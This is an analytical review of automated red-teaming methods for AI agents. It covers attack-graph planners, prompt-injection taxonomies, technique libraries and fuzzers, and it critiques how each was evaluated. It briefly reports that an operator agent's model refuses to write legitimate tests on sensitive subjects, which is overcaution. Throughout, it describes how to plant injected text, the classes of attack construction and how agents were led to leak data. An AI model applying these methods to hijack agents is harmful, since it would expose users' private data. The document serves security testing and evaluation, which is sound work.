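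The model then turns the path into a scenario. It chooses one of twelve causes, such as prompt injection, abuse of privileges or failed human oversight, and writes a harmless user request and a starting state for the services. HarmFlow itself represents how tools depend on one another, and any malicious influence enters only when the model writes the scenario. In the office example, HarmFlow would not link *read mail* to *list files*, because listing files needs nothing from the mail.

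After each run, X-AgentRed revises its paths. If the agent caused harm, it keeps the steps responsible and replaces others with neighbouring tools in the graph. If a step failed because something was missing, it corrects that tool's preconditions, updates the links and rebuilds the path leading to it. In one test, the agent had to report on a company's treasury but could not query a database because it had not logged in. X-AgentRed added the login and several lookups to the path, and the agent then posted the company's holdings to a channel with 214 members.

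The test environment had 30 services and 914 tools, and HarmFlow had 29,367 links. Some arithmetic shows how far they narrow the search. There are 914<sup>5</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, ordered chains of five tools. On average a tool has 29,367 / 914 ≈ 32 outgoing links, so the number of five-tool chains along links is roughly

914 × 32<sup>4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>9</sup>.

This is more than 600,000 times smaller, although the true count depends on how evenly the links are spread. For chains of twelve tools, the longest planned among X-AgentRed's successes, the same estimate still gives about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The graph rules out most of the senseless chains but leaves far too many to run, so X-AgentRed samples them.

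Narrowing the search this way is safe only if the links are correct. A missing link removes every chain that runs through it, and the repair procedure cannot directly detect the gap because it starts from steps that a test has tried. The graph also needs upkeep, since adding one tool to the 914 creates 1,828 new ordered pairs to consider.

### What X-AgentRed found

Jung and colleagues tested agents running on four models, with 250 scenarios for each. They compared X-AgentRed with two earlier programs, STAC and TRACE, which don't use an explicit graph of tools. The harmful path rate is the share of the 250 scenarios that met three conditions according to both judge models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: real harm occurred, its supposed cause was plausible, and every user request was harmless. Tool coverage is the share of the 914 tools that the runs used at least once, whether or not harm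 followed.

| Target model | Harmful path rate: X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE | Tool coverage: X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 37.1% | 15.1% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 14.2% | 34.6% |
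| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |

In total, X-AgentRed produced 192 harmful scenarios, STAC 105 and TRACE 27. The 192 followed 190 different planned paths, counted separately for each target, and covered all ten types of harm on the researchers' list. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to sort out a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent followed a planned route of twelve steps, none of them unusual on its own. It collected customer details, payment records and internal notes from several services, then posted them to a channel that an outside debt collector could read.

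The feedback contributed less than the name "self-evolving" suggests. Paths from plain random walks caused harm in 18.0% of scenarios, already well above STAC's rate. Variations on successful paths caused harm in 27.7%, and repaired paths in 15.5%. The rate also did not rise steadily over the five rounds of testing. On GLM-5.2, it was 20%, 44%, 30%, 36% and 28%.

X-AgentRed also needed fewer model calls to prepare a scenario, averaging 22 compared with 55 for STAC and 103 for TRACE. These counts exclude running the agent, which probably took more compute for X-AgentRed because its runs were much longer.

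### How much of the lead comes from the graph?

Each program ran once per target. If the scenarios were independent, the leads over STAC on Claude Opus 4.8 (19 successes to 15) and GPT-5.6 Sol (49 to 35) could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger leads on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (45 to 24) and GLM-5.2 (79 to 31).

Neither baseline was designed for this comparison. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is the user. A language model proposes a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful, and a second component runs each call in the environment and corrects those that fail. A third writes innocent-looking requests that would lead to every call except the last. The agent being tested receives these requests and their results as if it had already carried them out, and the attacker then has up to three turns to get it to make the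 final call. In the paper's own tests on eight models, including GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of 483 cases on average.

The success rate fell to 10.5% when Jung and colleagues ran STAC's scenarios from the beginning, without the invented history. On a subset of 390 cases, removing that history and making only the final request, in a single turn, had lowered STAC's success rate from 95.1% to 72.8%. Jung and colleagues also tested different models and had their judges apply stricter conditions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall.

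*TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) suits the setting even less. It starts from an openly harmful task and tries to get the agent to carry it out. The program holds about 20 general procedures, each listing the main operations of a type of task in order. It uses these to split the task into subtasks that look harmless, and picks the split with the best combination of low apparent harm and low difficulty. If the agent refuses a subtask, the program draws on a library of more than 30 conversational strategies and resumes at that point. On the AgentHazard benchmark, it succeeded in 97% of tasks against Anthropic's coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8.

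Jung and colleagues' version of TRACE scored 0.4% against an agent on the same model. Their version used only two tools per path, and their judges accepted only scenarios in which every user request was harmless. TRACE is designed to get harmful requests past an agent, so it could hardly score well under that rule. It also contains much written attack knowledge, so its low score is not evidence that methods with little such knowledge fail.

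The number of tool calls per run also differed, which directly affects tool coverage. X-AgentRed averaged 23.2 calls, STAC 7.8 and TRACE 3.3, not counting TRACE's repeated searches. Over 250 runs per target, X-AgentRed made about 5,800 calls and reached about 379 tools, while STAC made about 1,950 calls and reached about 127. Both therefore reached about one new tool per 15 calls. Keeping up that rate over three times as many calls is an achievement, because new tools get harder to find as coverage grows, but the experiment doesn't show that X-AgentRed would reach three times as many tools as STAC with the same number of calls.

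Follow-up messages may explain part of the harmful path rate. When a run had not yet caused harm, X-AgentRed wrote further user messages in response to what the agent had done. STAC had up to three such turns, and TRACE had none after its search. The judges found evidence of harm from the opening turn in 1.1% of X-AgentRed's scenarios, and in 19.2% by the end. Some long tasks would have needed several turns anyway, so the increase does not measure the effect of the follow-ups, but that effect could be large.

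The rates also depend heavily on the judges. For the agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, X-AgentRed's rate would have been 46.0% with Claude Opus 5 as the only judge and 23.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge. Requiring both to agree gave 19.6%, and accepting either would have given 50.0%. Jung and colleagues required both judges to agree for all three programs. They also read all 192 harmful runs themselves and found none that had merely fooled the judges. Claude Opus 4.8 simulated the tools' responses, so a real service might have rejected some of the calls.

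In a small test, Li and colleagues connected a GPT-4.1 agent to a working file system and a web browser and compared two attackers on 32 matched tasks. The attacker with a prepared and tested chain of calls succeeded in 35.5% of cases, and the one that improvised succeeded in 12.5%. Planning the chain in advance helped, but a language model had proposed these chains without using a graph.

### A graph that changes with the evidence

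ASPIRE's graph traces the planted text through the agent. A typical path runs from a place where outsiders can write, through the tool that reads it and the agent's planning, to an action and its lasting effect. He and colleagues derive the first version from the tool descriptions, then update it after every test. Each edge has a record of its test results and a status: untested, supported, blocked, conditional (it works only in some circumstances) or saturated (more tests are unlikely to reveal anything new).

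In their example, the text was planted in a calendar entry. The agent read it in all four tests and then sent an email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and nobody had yet tested whether the text could reach the agent's long-term memory. Testing thus adds evidence about the model's decisions to the graph. ATAG takes such evidence from published attacks, and HarmFlow leaves it out.

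Two language-model components use the graph to choose the next tests. The explore expert looks for harms that ASPIRE has not yet achieved and for neglected entry points. The exploit expert checks whether confirmed weaknesses can also be exploited through another entry point or with another method. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds. A proposal specifies only a consequence, an injection method and a place to plant the text. A separate component then writes that text and the user's request that will lead the agent to it.

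When a test fails, an evaluator works out where it stopped, and ASPIRE changes a different part of the test depending on the answer:

| Where the attempt stopped | What ASPIRE changes |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the planted text | the entry point, or the request that should lead to it |
| It read the text and ignored it | the user's request |
| It refused repeatedly after reading | the entry point |
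| It planned the action but did not take it | the user's request |
| It called the tool with invalid details | the details, using ones that exist in the environment |

ASPIRE's strategy memory carries over between runs. One lesson in it is not to reword a text and try it again in the same place after the agent has refused it there. This lesson is based on earlier runs, in which all 23 such attempts failed in the Slack setting and 14 of 22 failed in banking. ASPIRE weakens or ignores a lesson when evidence from the current agent contradicts it.

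He and colleagues ran ASPIRE in the four AgentDojo settings and three from the AgentDyn benchmark (daily life, GitHub and shopping). The agents ran on Gemini-3.7-Flash. ASPIRE's success rate per executed test was between 15.9% and 54.1%, depending mostly on the attacking model. The baselines were AgentXploit and VeriGrey, two generic search methods, and a free-form attacker, a language model that could freely probe the agent and revise its tests. None exceeded 0.7%.

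Across the seven settings, ASPIRE succeeded through all 27 entry points and used 52 of the 90 tools that change something. Most of the unused tools were in AgentDyn, where it reached only 27 of 63 because many actions there require several earlier steps. One successful test placed the attack text in the title of a Slack channel with no messages, and the agent invited an outsider to the workspace.

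He and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. Without the graph, the success rate fell to 0.0% in every setting. With the graph kept but a single general model replacing the two experts, ASPIRE succeeded in 34.7% of AgentDojo tests instead of 52.4%, and in 25.2% of AgentDyn tests instead of 37.8%. Explore-only runs found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, meaning different combinations of consequence, method and entry point, while exploit-only runs found only 24, although their success rates were close, at 40.0% and 45.5%. The two experts together found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%. Strategy memory added about seven percentage points on average across four attacking models.

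### Why ASPIRE's baselines scored almost nothing

The two published baselines had to use the benchmark's own user requests and attacker goals and could change only the planted text, while ASPIRE could choose the goal and write the request. This is a large advantage, since three of the five responses in the table above can involve changing the request. For actions such as placing an order or altering a code repository, ASPIRE's instructions require the request to authorise completing the step. In the Slack test, the user had asked the agent to look for pending onboarding records and finish any remaining steps.

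People do give agents such open-ended instructions, so weaknesses found this way matter to an agent's owner. But an agent that acts on a record after being told to act on records makes a more understandable mistake than one that abandons a request for a summary, so success rates for the two situations are not comparable. The baselines do work against an older Gemini model, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain their scores.

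The success rate also favours ASPIRE because it is a share of executed tests, and the exploit expert uses up to half of those tests on variations of attacks that have already worked. The number of distinct vulnerabilities found is a better measure of what an owner learns, but He and colleagues could not compare it across programs because the baselines had too few successes.

The fall to 0.0% without the graph may show only that ASPIRE depends on its graph, not how much the knowledge in the graph is worth. The graph supplies the list of candidate tests from which the experts choose, and it matches each planted text with a tool that will read it, so removing it may have disabled the rest of the program. He and colleagues conclude from the result that language models cannot find workable multi-step attacks without such a graph. STAC is a partial counterexample, since its language model proposes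 chains without a graph and some of them work, though with the user as the attacker.

### A fair test of the graph alone

Neither study isolates the graph. X-AgentRed has no version without it, and no version of ASPIRE works with fixed user requests. A fair test would keep everything else the same: the attacking model, the agent and its tools, the user requests and attacker goals, the component that writes the scenarios, the number of follow-up messages, the length of the planned paths, the total number of tool calls and the judges. It would repeat each condition several times, and only the source of the paths would differ:

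- walks along the links of the graph;
- chains that the same language model proposes from the same tool descriptions;
- random sequences of tools;
- walks along a graph with the same number of links per tool, but with the links shuffled.

The shuffled graph is the most informative control. Random walks spread tests across many tools even when the links are meaningless, and that variety alone may uncover weaknesses. If the shuffled graph did as well as the real one, X-AgentRed's advantage would come from variety rather than from knowledge of which tools enable others. Jung and colleagues found more harm in runs where the agent used more of the planned tools, but they note that this does not show that the plan caused the harm.

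The ASPIRE evaluation lacks an experiment in which both programs use the same requests and goals. VeriGrey could be given the ones ASPIRE wrote, and ASPIRE could attack the benchmark's original pairs. If VeriGrey's rate rose sharply with ASPIRE's requests, most of the gap would come from what the user asks the agent to do.

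## How does a catalogue of attack techniques become a set of tests?

An attack graph shows where planted text could lead an agent, but someone still has to write the text. Catalogues of attack techniques list ways to do that. A tester picks entries, writes attacks that use them, runs the attacks and counts the entries the tests have covered. Whether that count means much depends on how the catalogue divides attacks.

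### What the main catalogues sort by

MITRE ATLAS extends the tactics and techniques of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique has a maturity level that reflects the evidence for it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes early scripts for emulating such attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE plans to connect the scripts to CALDERA.

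OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes two top-ten lists of risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. The first includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. PIAtlas sorts attacks only by how the injected text is built.

The OWASP list classifies the theft of the contract in the office example as a prompt injection that discloses sensitive information, however the attacker words the email. PIAtlas puts an email that imitates a system notice in a different class from one that invents a deadline. ATLAS has entries for some ways of constructing an attack, but Damianakis and Psounis found that it mixes them with delivery routes, goals and stages of an attack.

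Most entries in a list of risks describe what could go wrong, not how to cause it, so the list can't generate attacks by itself. From the entry "Disclosure of sensitive information", a tester knows what to check for after a run, but not what text to plant or where to plant it. The prompt-injection entry is closer to a method, but it doesn't narrow down the text an attacker might write. Risk lists therefore work better as labels for results, or as a source of goals that another component turns into attacks.

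A catalogue used to drive a search should sort attacks by one property at a time. Suppose a single list contains four delivery routes, six constructions and five goals. Six tests can cover all 15 entries if each uses a different construction and together they include every route and goal. The list would then look complete, even though the tests cover only 5% of the 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 possible combinations. Entries also must not overlap, or one attack will count twice, and they must be concrete enough to turn into tests. "Claim that a manager has approved the request" is nearly a specification, while "social engineering" leaves the tester to devise most of the attack.

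### Six classes from six decisions

Damianakis and Psounis started by asking which parts of an injected text an attacker could change to make a model comply while the request itself stayed the same, rather than by grouping known attacks. To answer this, they describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines a class of attack. They offer this as a simplified account of the model's behaviour, not its internal workings.

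| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 7 | make sharing the contract look like a step in the summary |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 5 | format the text like a tool result |
| Obfuscation | how easily a check can read the text | 8 | write the request in another language |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 7 | claim that a manager has approved |
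| Scenario framing | the situation | 4 | describe the session as a simulation |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 3 | demand a format that leaves no room to refuse |

The 34 techniques divide further into 131 sub-techniques, the recognisable forms that techniques take in real texts.

Each label applies to the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, so an attack with several such stretches can belong to several classes. Difficult cases are decided by boundary rules. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if it is made through fake formatting and social engineering if it is made in plain prose. Arguing that a model should not refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Obfuscation is the only class that can share a stretch of text with another class, because it rewrites the words in that stretch.

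### What known attacks look like on this map

To compare the classes with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into PICorpus, which contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 of these, made up of 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the text supporting each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Because only one person labelled the records, these scores don't show whether other people would agree.

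The attacks usually combine techniques. The median benchmark template uses three techniques from two classes, and 77% of templates stay within one or two classes. Thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 look similar. None required more than three classes, and all involved instruction manipulation. But many of them depended on how the attack was delivered, such as in text hidden from human readers in a web page's code. A tester who covers all six classes through only one delivery route could miss attacks like these.

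Common agent benchmarks cover only some of the six classes. ASB and InjecAgent cover two each, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four each, counting a class if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. None of the four contains scenario framing, such as text telling the agent it is in a simulation, so a defence can block all their attacks without being tested against this class.

The competition entries had a different mix:

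| Share of templates using the class | AgentDojo | All thirteen benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 94% | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 8% | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 89% | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 0% | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour classes that benchmarks undersample. The evidence is strongest for obfuscation. It is weaker for social engineering, because ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains almost none. Without ASB, the benchmarks' share of social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. AgentDojo uses both social engineering and structural spoofing more often than the competitors did. The competition figures come from a single contest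 about email, and they describe attempts, most of which failed: only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal.

A tester could also use the classes to organise a search, trying all six and then varying the wording within those that look promising. This would help most if attacks with the same construction resembled each other. Damianakis and Psounis tested for this resemblance with an encoder, a model that turns texts into points so that similar texts lie close together. When they instructed it to represent construction, the agreement between its clusters and the labels was about halfway between chance and perfect, clearly better than without the instruction. But among pairs of templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques, only 0.3% landed in the same cluster, against 15% of random pairs. The clusters still depended heavily on each benchmark's writing style. Damianakis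 and Psounis present the two-level search as a design idea and do not claim that it saves time.

### Fixed suites and agents that pick from a library

The most direct way to use a catalogue is to write attacks for each entry and replay this fixed suite against every new version of a system. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, has dozens of categories of probes, and detectors that analyse the responses. Results are easy to repeat and compare, but someone must decide which attacks suit the target.

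*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system from the security company Dreadnode that uses a language model agent to choose and combine attack techniques. The system has more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. A strategy is a procedure for finding an attack, such as escalating gradually over a conversation. A transform rewrites a prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it, and a scorer judges the response. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects the components, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and reports the results. The system then labels each finding with the matching OWASP and ATLAS categories.

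In Dheekonda and colleagues' case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout, a chat model released in April 2025, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours. They report a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. In the same results, however, only 401 attacks (59.5%) are classified as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, and the other 253 as refusals. That leaves 152 findings, the same as the number rated low-severity, so the 85% apparently includes responses that the system also counted as refusals.

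The rates for individual strategies are 96%, 100% and 100%. They can't have the same denominator as the overall rate, because the overall rate would then be at least 96%. They may be percentages of goals rather than of attacks.

The study also used little of the library. It tried three strategies, each with four different transforms and with none, which gives 15 of more than 20,000 possible pairings, though many of the rest would make no sense for a text-only model. Applying all 15 to all 68 goals would have taken 1,020 attacks. The experiment shows that an agent can assemble and run attacks quickly, but Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare its choices with an expert's or with random ones, so it is unclear whether the agent chooses well. The target was a chat model, so the results provide little evidence about hijacking an agent through its tools.

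The operator agent also leaves gaps in the tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, that the model behind the agent sometimes refuses to write legitimate tests on sensitive subjects. A technique can therefore be in the library without ever being tried on the target.

### Techniques in a prompt, and a grid that forces variety

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) puts only seven techniques into an attacking model's instructions, each with a name, a definition and examples. At each conversational turn, the attacking model notes how the target responded, assesses its progress toward the goal, picks a strategy and writes the next message. A technique can be added by writing a new description, without retraining the model.

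In 2024 jailbreak tests on chat models, GOAT got at least one unsafe response for 97% of 100 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4-Turbo, using up to ten five-turn conversations per request. GOAT outperformed Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually, when both used the same attacking model, but Pavlova and colleagues did not test GOAT without its seven techniques.

GOAT's attacker also used the techniques unevenly. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, it overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical situation and often assigned the target a persona, both of which PIAtlas would class as scenario framing. It used the other techniques more often in later turns. This count excludes failed conversations, so it may partly reflect what worked best on that model. Even so, listing a technique in a prompt doesn't ensure that the attacker will test it.

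Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, had already found a way to enforce variety. They arranged ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack in a grid, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick an existing prompt at random, and pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, once for the new risk and once for the new style.
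3. Send the result to the target, unless it is too similar to the original.
4. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep the more effective prompt.

Choosing the cell before writing the prompt matters because the rewriting model could otherwise miss whole categories. A successful prompt in one cell can also become the starting point for a prompt in another. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the full method outperformed two versions without this transfer, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only varied prompts within their own cell. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from the small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models they tested. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later kept several prompts per cell.

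A full grid is still weaker evidence of coverage than it looks, because Samvelyan and colleagues file each prompt under the style they asked for without using a classifier to check that the prompt uses it. A prompt in the "role play" cell could succeed for some other reason.

### Spreading tests over outcomes and tool paths

A grid of risks and styles leaves out the actions through which an agent causes harm. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates tests that vary in the specific harm, the sequence of tool calls that leads to it, and whether the danger comes from the user or the environment. The program starts with the agent's tool descriptions and a broad risk category, such as leaking private information. A language model proposes specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and then writes tests for each outcome one at a time. The program shows the model the earlier tests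 each time and requires the new one to use a different tool path or source of danger.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 16 agents, with four risk categories per agent and 30 tests per category, for 1,920 tests in total. They counted the distinct tool paths that the tests were meant to produce:

| How the tests arose | Tests per agent and category | Distinct tool paths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark (Agent-SafetyBench) | 6.7 on average | 5.8 |
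| One step, each test written independently | 30 | 15.6 |
| Outcomes first, then independent tests | 30 | 18.3 |
| Outcomes first, then tests written with earlier ones in view | 30 | 28.4 |

Showing the model its earlier tests accounts for most of the gain. The comparison with the fixed benchmark depends mainly on the number of tests. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own set to 429 tests, the same number as the benchmark, it averaged 6.6 distinct paths, compared with the benchmark's 5.8. At that size, the average can't exceed 6.7 paths because there are only 6.7 tests on average, so no method could beat the benchmark by much.

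Zhou and colleagues summarise the improvement as 2 to 2.5 times the coverage. The lower figure roughly matches the result for tool paths, with 1.8 times as many (28.4 against 15.6), and the higher one refers to outcomes. In the main experiment, though, SIRAJ proposed six outcomes per category, while the one-step method reached 6.68 without planning them. SIRAJ covers more outcomes than the one-step method only when it proposes more than six, and Zhou and colleagues tried up to 15. The third kind of variety didn't increase, as danger came from the environment in slightly more than half of the tests under all three generation methods.

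This coverage measures planned tool paths, so a path counts even if the agent refuses at the first step. Zhou and colleagues examined successful attacks on agents running on GPT-5-mini and found that the agent had carried out the whole planned path in 63.5% of them.

A second stage makes the tests harder to refuse. An attacking model receives a list of 13 strategies, such as urgency, technical language and role play, plus an open "other" option, and has three attempts to revise each refused test. Zhou and colleagues varied how much information the attacker, DeepSeek-R1, received about its failures. Against GPT-5-mini, its revisions succeeded on 34.2% of the refused tests when it started afresh each time, 37.8% when it was given its failed attempts, and 45.6% when it was also given what the agent had done. Requiring it to reason under four headings (what the test is for, why earlier attempts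 failed, which strategies to use and how to apply them) raised the rate to 50.3%.

Training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on R1's successful attempts and then by trial and error raised its success rate from 25.9% to 49.7%. Training it only on the finished tests, without the reasoning or the trial-and-error stage, raised the rate to 37.3%. The ability to diagnose a failure therefore seems to help more than a stock of examples. None of these experiments removes the list of strategies, so they don't show how much the list contributes.

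### Can a complete sweep be misleading?

The main objection to all these methods is that a catalogue records past attacks. An agent may withstand every attack listed and still fail against a new one, and its owner may stop looking for weaknesses after seeing so many passed tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) therefore recommends repeated testing with varied attack generators rather than a fixed suite. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that no fixed catalogue can be assumed to cover every attack, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform their agent where there is little attack history.

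A sweep can also miss attacks that the catalogue already contains. If a technique succeeds in 2% of attempts, a tester would need 149 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Combinations add many more cases to test, since 34 techniques can form 5,984 different groups of three. Damianakis and Psounis suggest concentrating on classes that often occur together in known attacks. This makes the work manageable, but it biases the search toward combinations that attackers have already used.

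They answer the main objection by arguing that the six classes come from an account of how models handle instructions, so a new trick will usually be a new technique within an existing class. They call this a falsifiable hypothesis and checked it against 1,488 categories extracted from 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes. Of these, 779 matched at least one class, the other 709 concerned something else, such as goals or delivery, and none required a seventh class.

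That test is weaker than the numbers make it appear, because the labelling rules count any injected text that fits no other class as instruction manipulation. An attack that works in an entirely new way would therefore still receive a label. A more demanding test would use pairs of texts that match in all six parts, make the same request and arrive by the same route. If one text in a pair consistently succeeded more often than the other, something outside the six parts would have to explain the difference.

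The rules for revising the catalogue are also cautious. Damianakis and Psounis will add a class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, does not fit within an existing class as a technique, recurs in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defence. These conditions prevent near-duplicates, but they also mean that a new kind of attack will have its first victims before it has its own class.

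## How does generic search work, and how much attacker knowledge does it already contain?

Generic search repeatedly tries, scores and varies candidate attacks. Because it doesn't follow a list of techniques, it could in principle find one that nobody has catalogued. But the published search programs start with texts, instructions or trained models that already contain a good deal of attack knowledge. That knowledge shapes the results, although nobody presents it as a model of how attacks work.

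### When almost every answer is "no"

Search has to rank failed attacks by how close they came to working. A check of whether the agent shared the contract can't do that, because it returns only yes or no. Suppose each attack text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on the office assistant. A tester who tries 100 texts has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) of seeing at least one success. Otherwise, all 100 failures get the same score, so choosing among them by score is no better than choosing at random.

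Search programs deal with this by starting from attacks that sometimes work, trying attacks on weaker targets first, or measuring partial progress. The starting attacks are usually ones that people wrote.

### Fuzzing from a stock of templates

Software testers have long used fuzzing, in which a program feeds many altered inputs to the software under test and watches for failures. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) adapts fuzzing to indirect prompt injection. Its attack templates come from research papers, online sources and the researchers' own heuristics, and have slots for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. A small helper model alters a template by shortening, expanding or rephrasing it, imitating its style, or combining it with another.

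AgentVigil tries each new template on many scenarios, which turns a yes-or-no signal into a fraction. The score also rewards breaking scenarios that no earlier template had broken:

score = successes / scenarios tried + w × newly broken scenarios / scenarios tried.

For example, if a template breaks 10 of 40 scenarios, 4 of them for the first time, and w is 0.5, the score is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

To choose the next template to alter, the program calculates a priority for each one:

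priority = score + c × √( ln(N + 1) / n ).

Here n is the number of descendants the template has produced so far, N is the sum of these counts over all templates, and c sets how much the program favours neglected templates. (The published formula also includes a tiny constant, which hardly matters once n is at least 1.) With three templates and N = 25, the choice depends on c:

| Template | Score | n | Priority if c = 0.2 | Priority if c = 0.5 |
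|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20 | **0.68** | 0.80 |
| B | 0.45 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.56 | **1.10** |

With the lower value, the program keeps working on its best template, while the higher one makes it return to a poor template that it has barely explored. Wang, Siu and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search because a tree records which template each new one came from. Unlike game-playing programs that use this method, AgentVigil ranks all its templates without looking several moves ahead.

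In the main experiment, AgentVigil attacked an AgentDojo agent running on o3-mini, using 142 scenarios for the search and 173 for testing. Ten rounds of search produced only 30 new templates. AgentDojo's hand-written attacks succeeded in 38% of the search scenarios. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63% before any search, and the search raised this to 71%. So 25 of the 33 percentage points gained came from the starting templates, and 8 came from the search. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, the corresponding rates were 36%, 54% and 70%, so the search contributed almost half of the gain.

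When Wang, Siu and colleagues replaced their seed templates with AgentDojo's own attacks, progress levelled off after about four rounds, well below the level the full version reached. Selecting templates at random also slowed progress. Neither experiment shows how well fuzzing works without expert seeds, because experts also wrote AgentDojo's attacks.

The search also produced attacks specialised to its target model. With o3-mini, the five best templates succeeded in 65% of the test scenarios, compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks. They did worse than the hand-written attacks with GPT-4o (19% compared with 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% compared with 8%). An owner who changes the model behind an agent therefore can't assume that attacks evolved on the old model are still the strongest.

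### Tool calls as partial progress

VeriGrey adds an intermediate signal that a yes-or-no check lacks. If a failed text is the first to make the office assistant list the files, VeriGrey keeps it as a seed and generates extra variants of it, one for a new tool, one for a new pair of consecutive calls and one for a new complete sequence. The idea comes from software fuzzers, which keep inputs that reach unexplored code branches. Zhang and colleagues argue that code branches mean little in an agent, because the same code runs whatever the model decides.

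VeriGrey had up to 100 agent runs for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attacker goals per task. Its score was the share of those goals it achieved at least once. The evaluation compared it with an in-house fuzzer modeled on AgentVigil, whose code was not public.

| Model behind the agent | Comparison fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
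| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

VeriGrey differs from that fuzzer in two main ways. One is the feedback from tool calls. The other is a hand-written instruction telling the rewriting model to make the attacker's task look essential to the user's. Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn on GPT-4.1. Together with the comparison fuzzer, which has neither, this gives four combinations:

| | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
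|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewriting | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Rewriting that links the two tasks | 59.6% | 70.7% |

The feedback adds 6 to 11 points and the instruction adds 22 to 27, so most of VeriGrey's advantage over a plain fuzzer on this model comes from the instruction, which is human advice that fits in a sentence. The comparison is approximate because the fuzzer in the top left corner is a separate program. In the lower row, the rewriting model also receives the user's request, so part of the gain may come from knowing the target's task rather than knowing how to exploit it.

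Feedback mattered more for attacker goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, many of which take several steps. Removing it cut the success rate on these goals from 43.3% to 21.6%. Near misses are most informative here because an agent can complete some of the steps without reaching the goal.

### Evolution across a grid

*T-MAP* (2026) applies evolutionary search to agents, extending the grid that Rainbow Teaming used for chat models. It sends its attacks as user requests, so it tests an agent's resistance to a malicious user, not to planted text. Its 64-cell grid, or archive, pairs eight kinds of risk with eight styles of attack. Both sets of categories come from earlier research.

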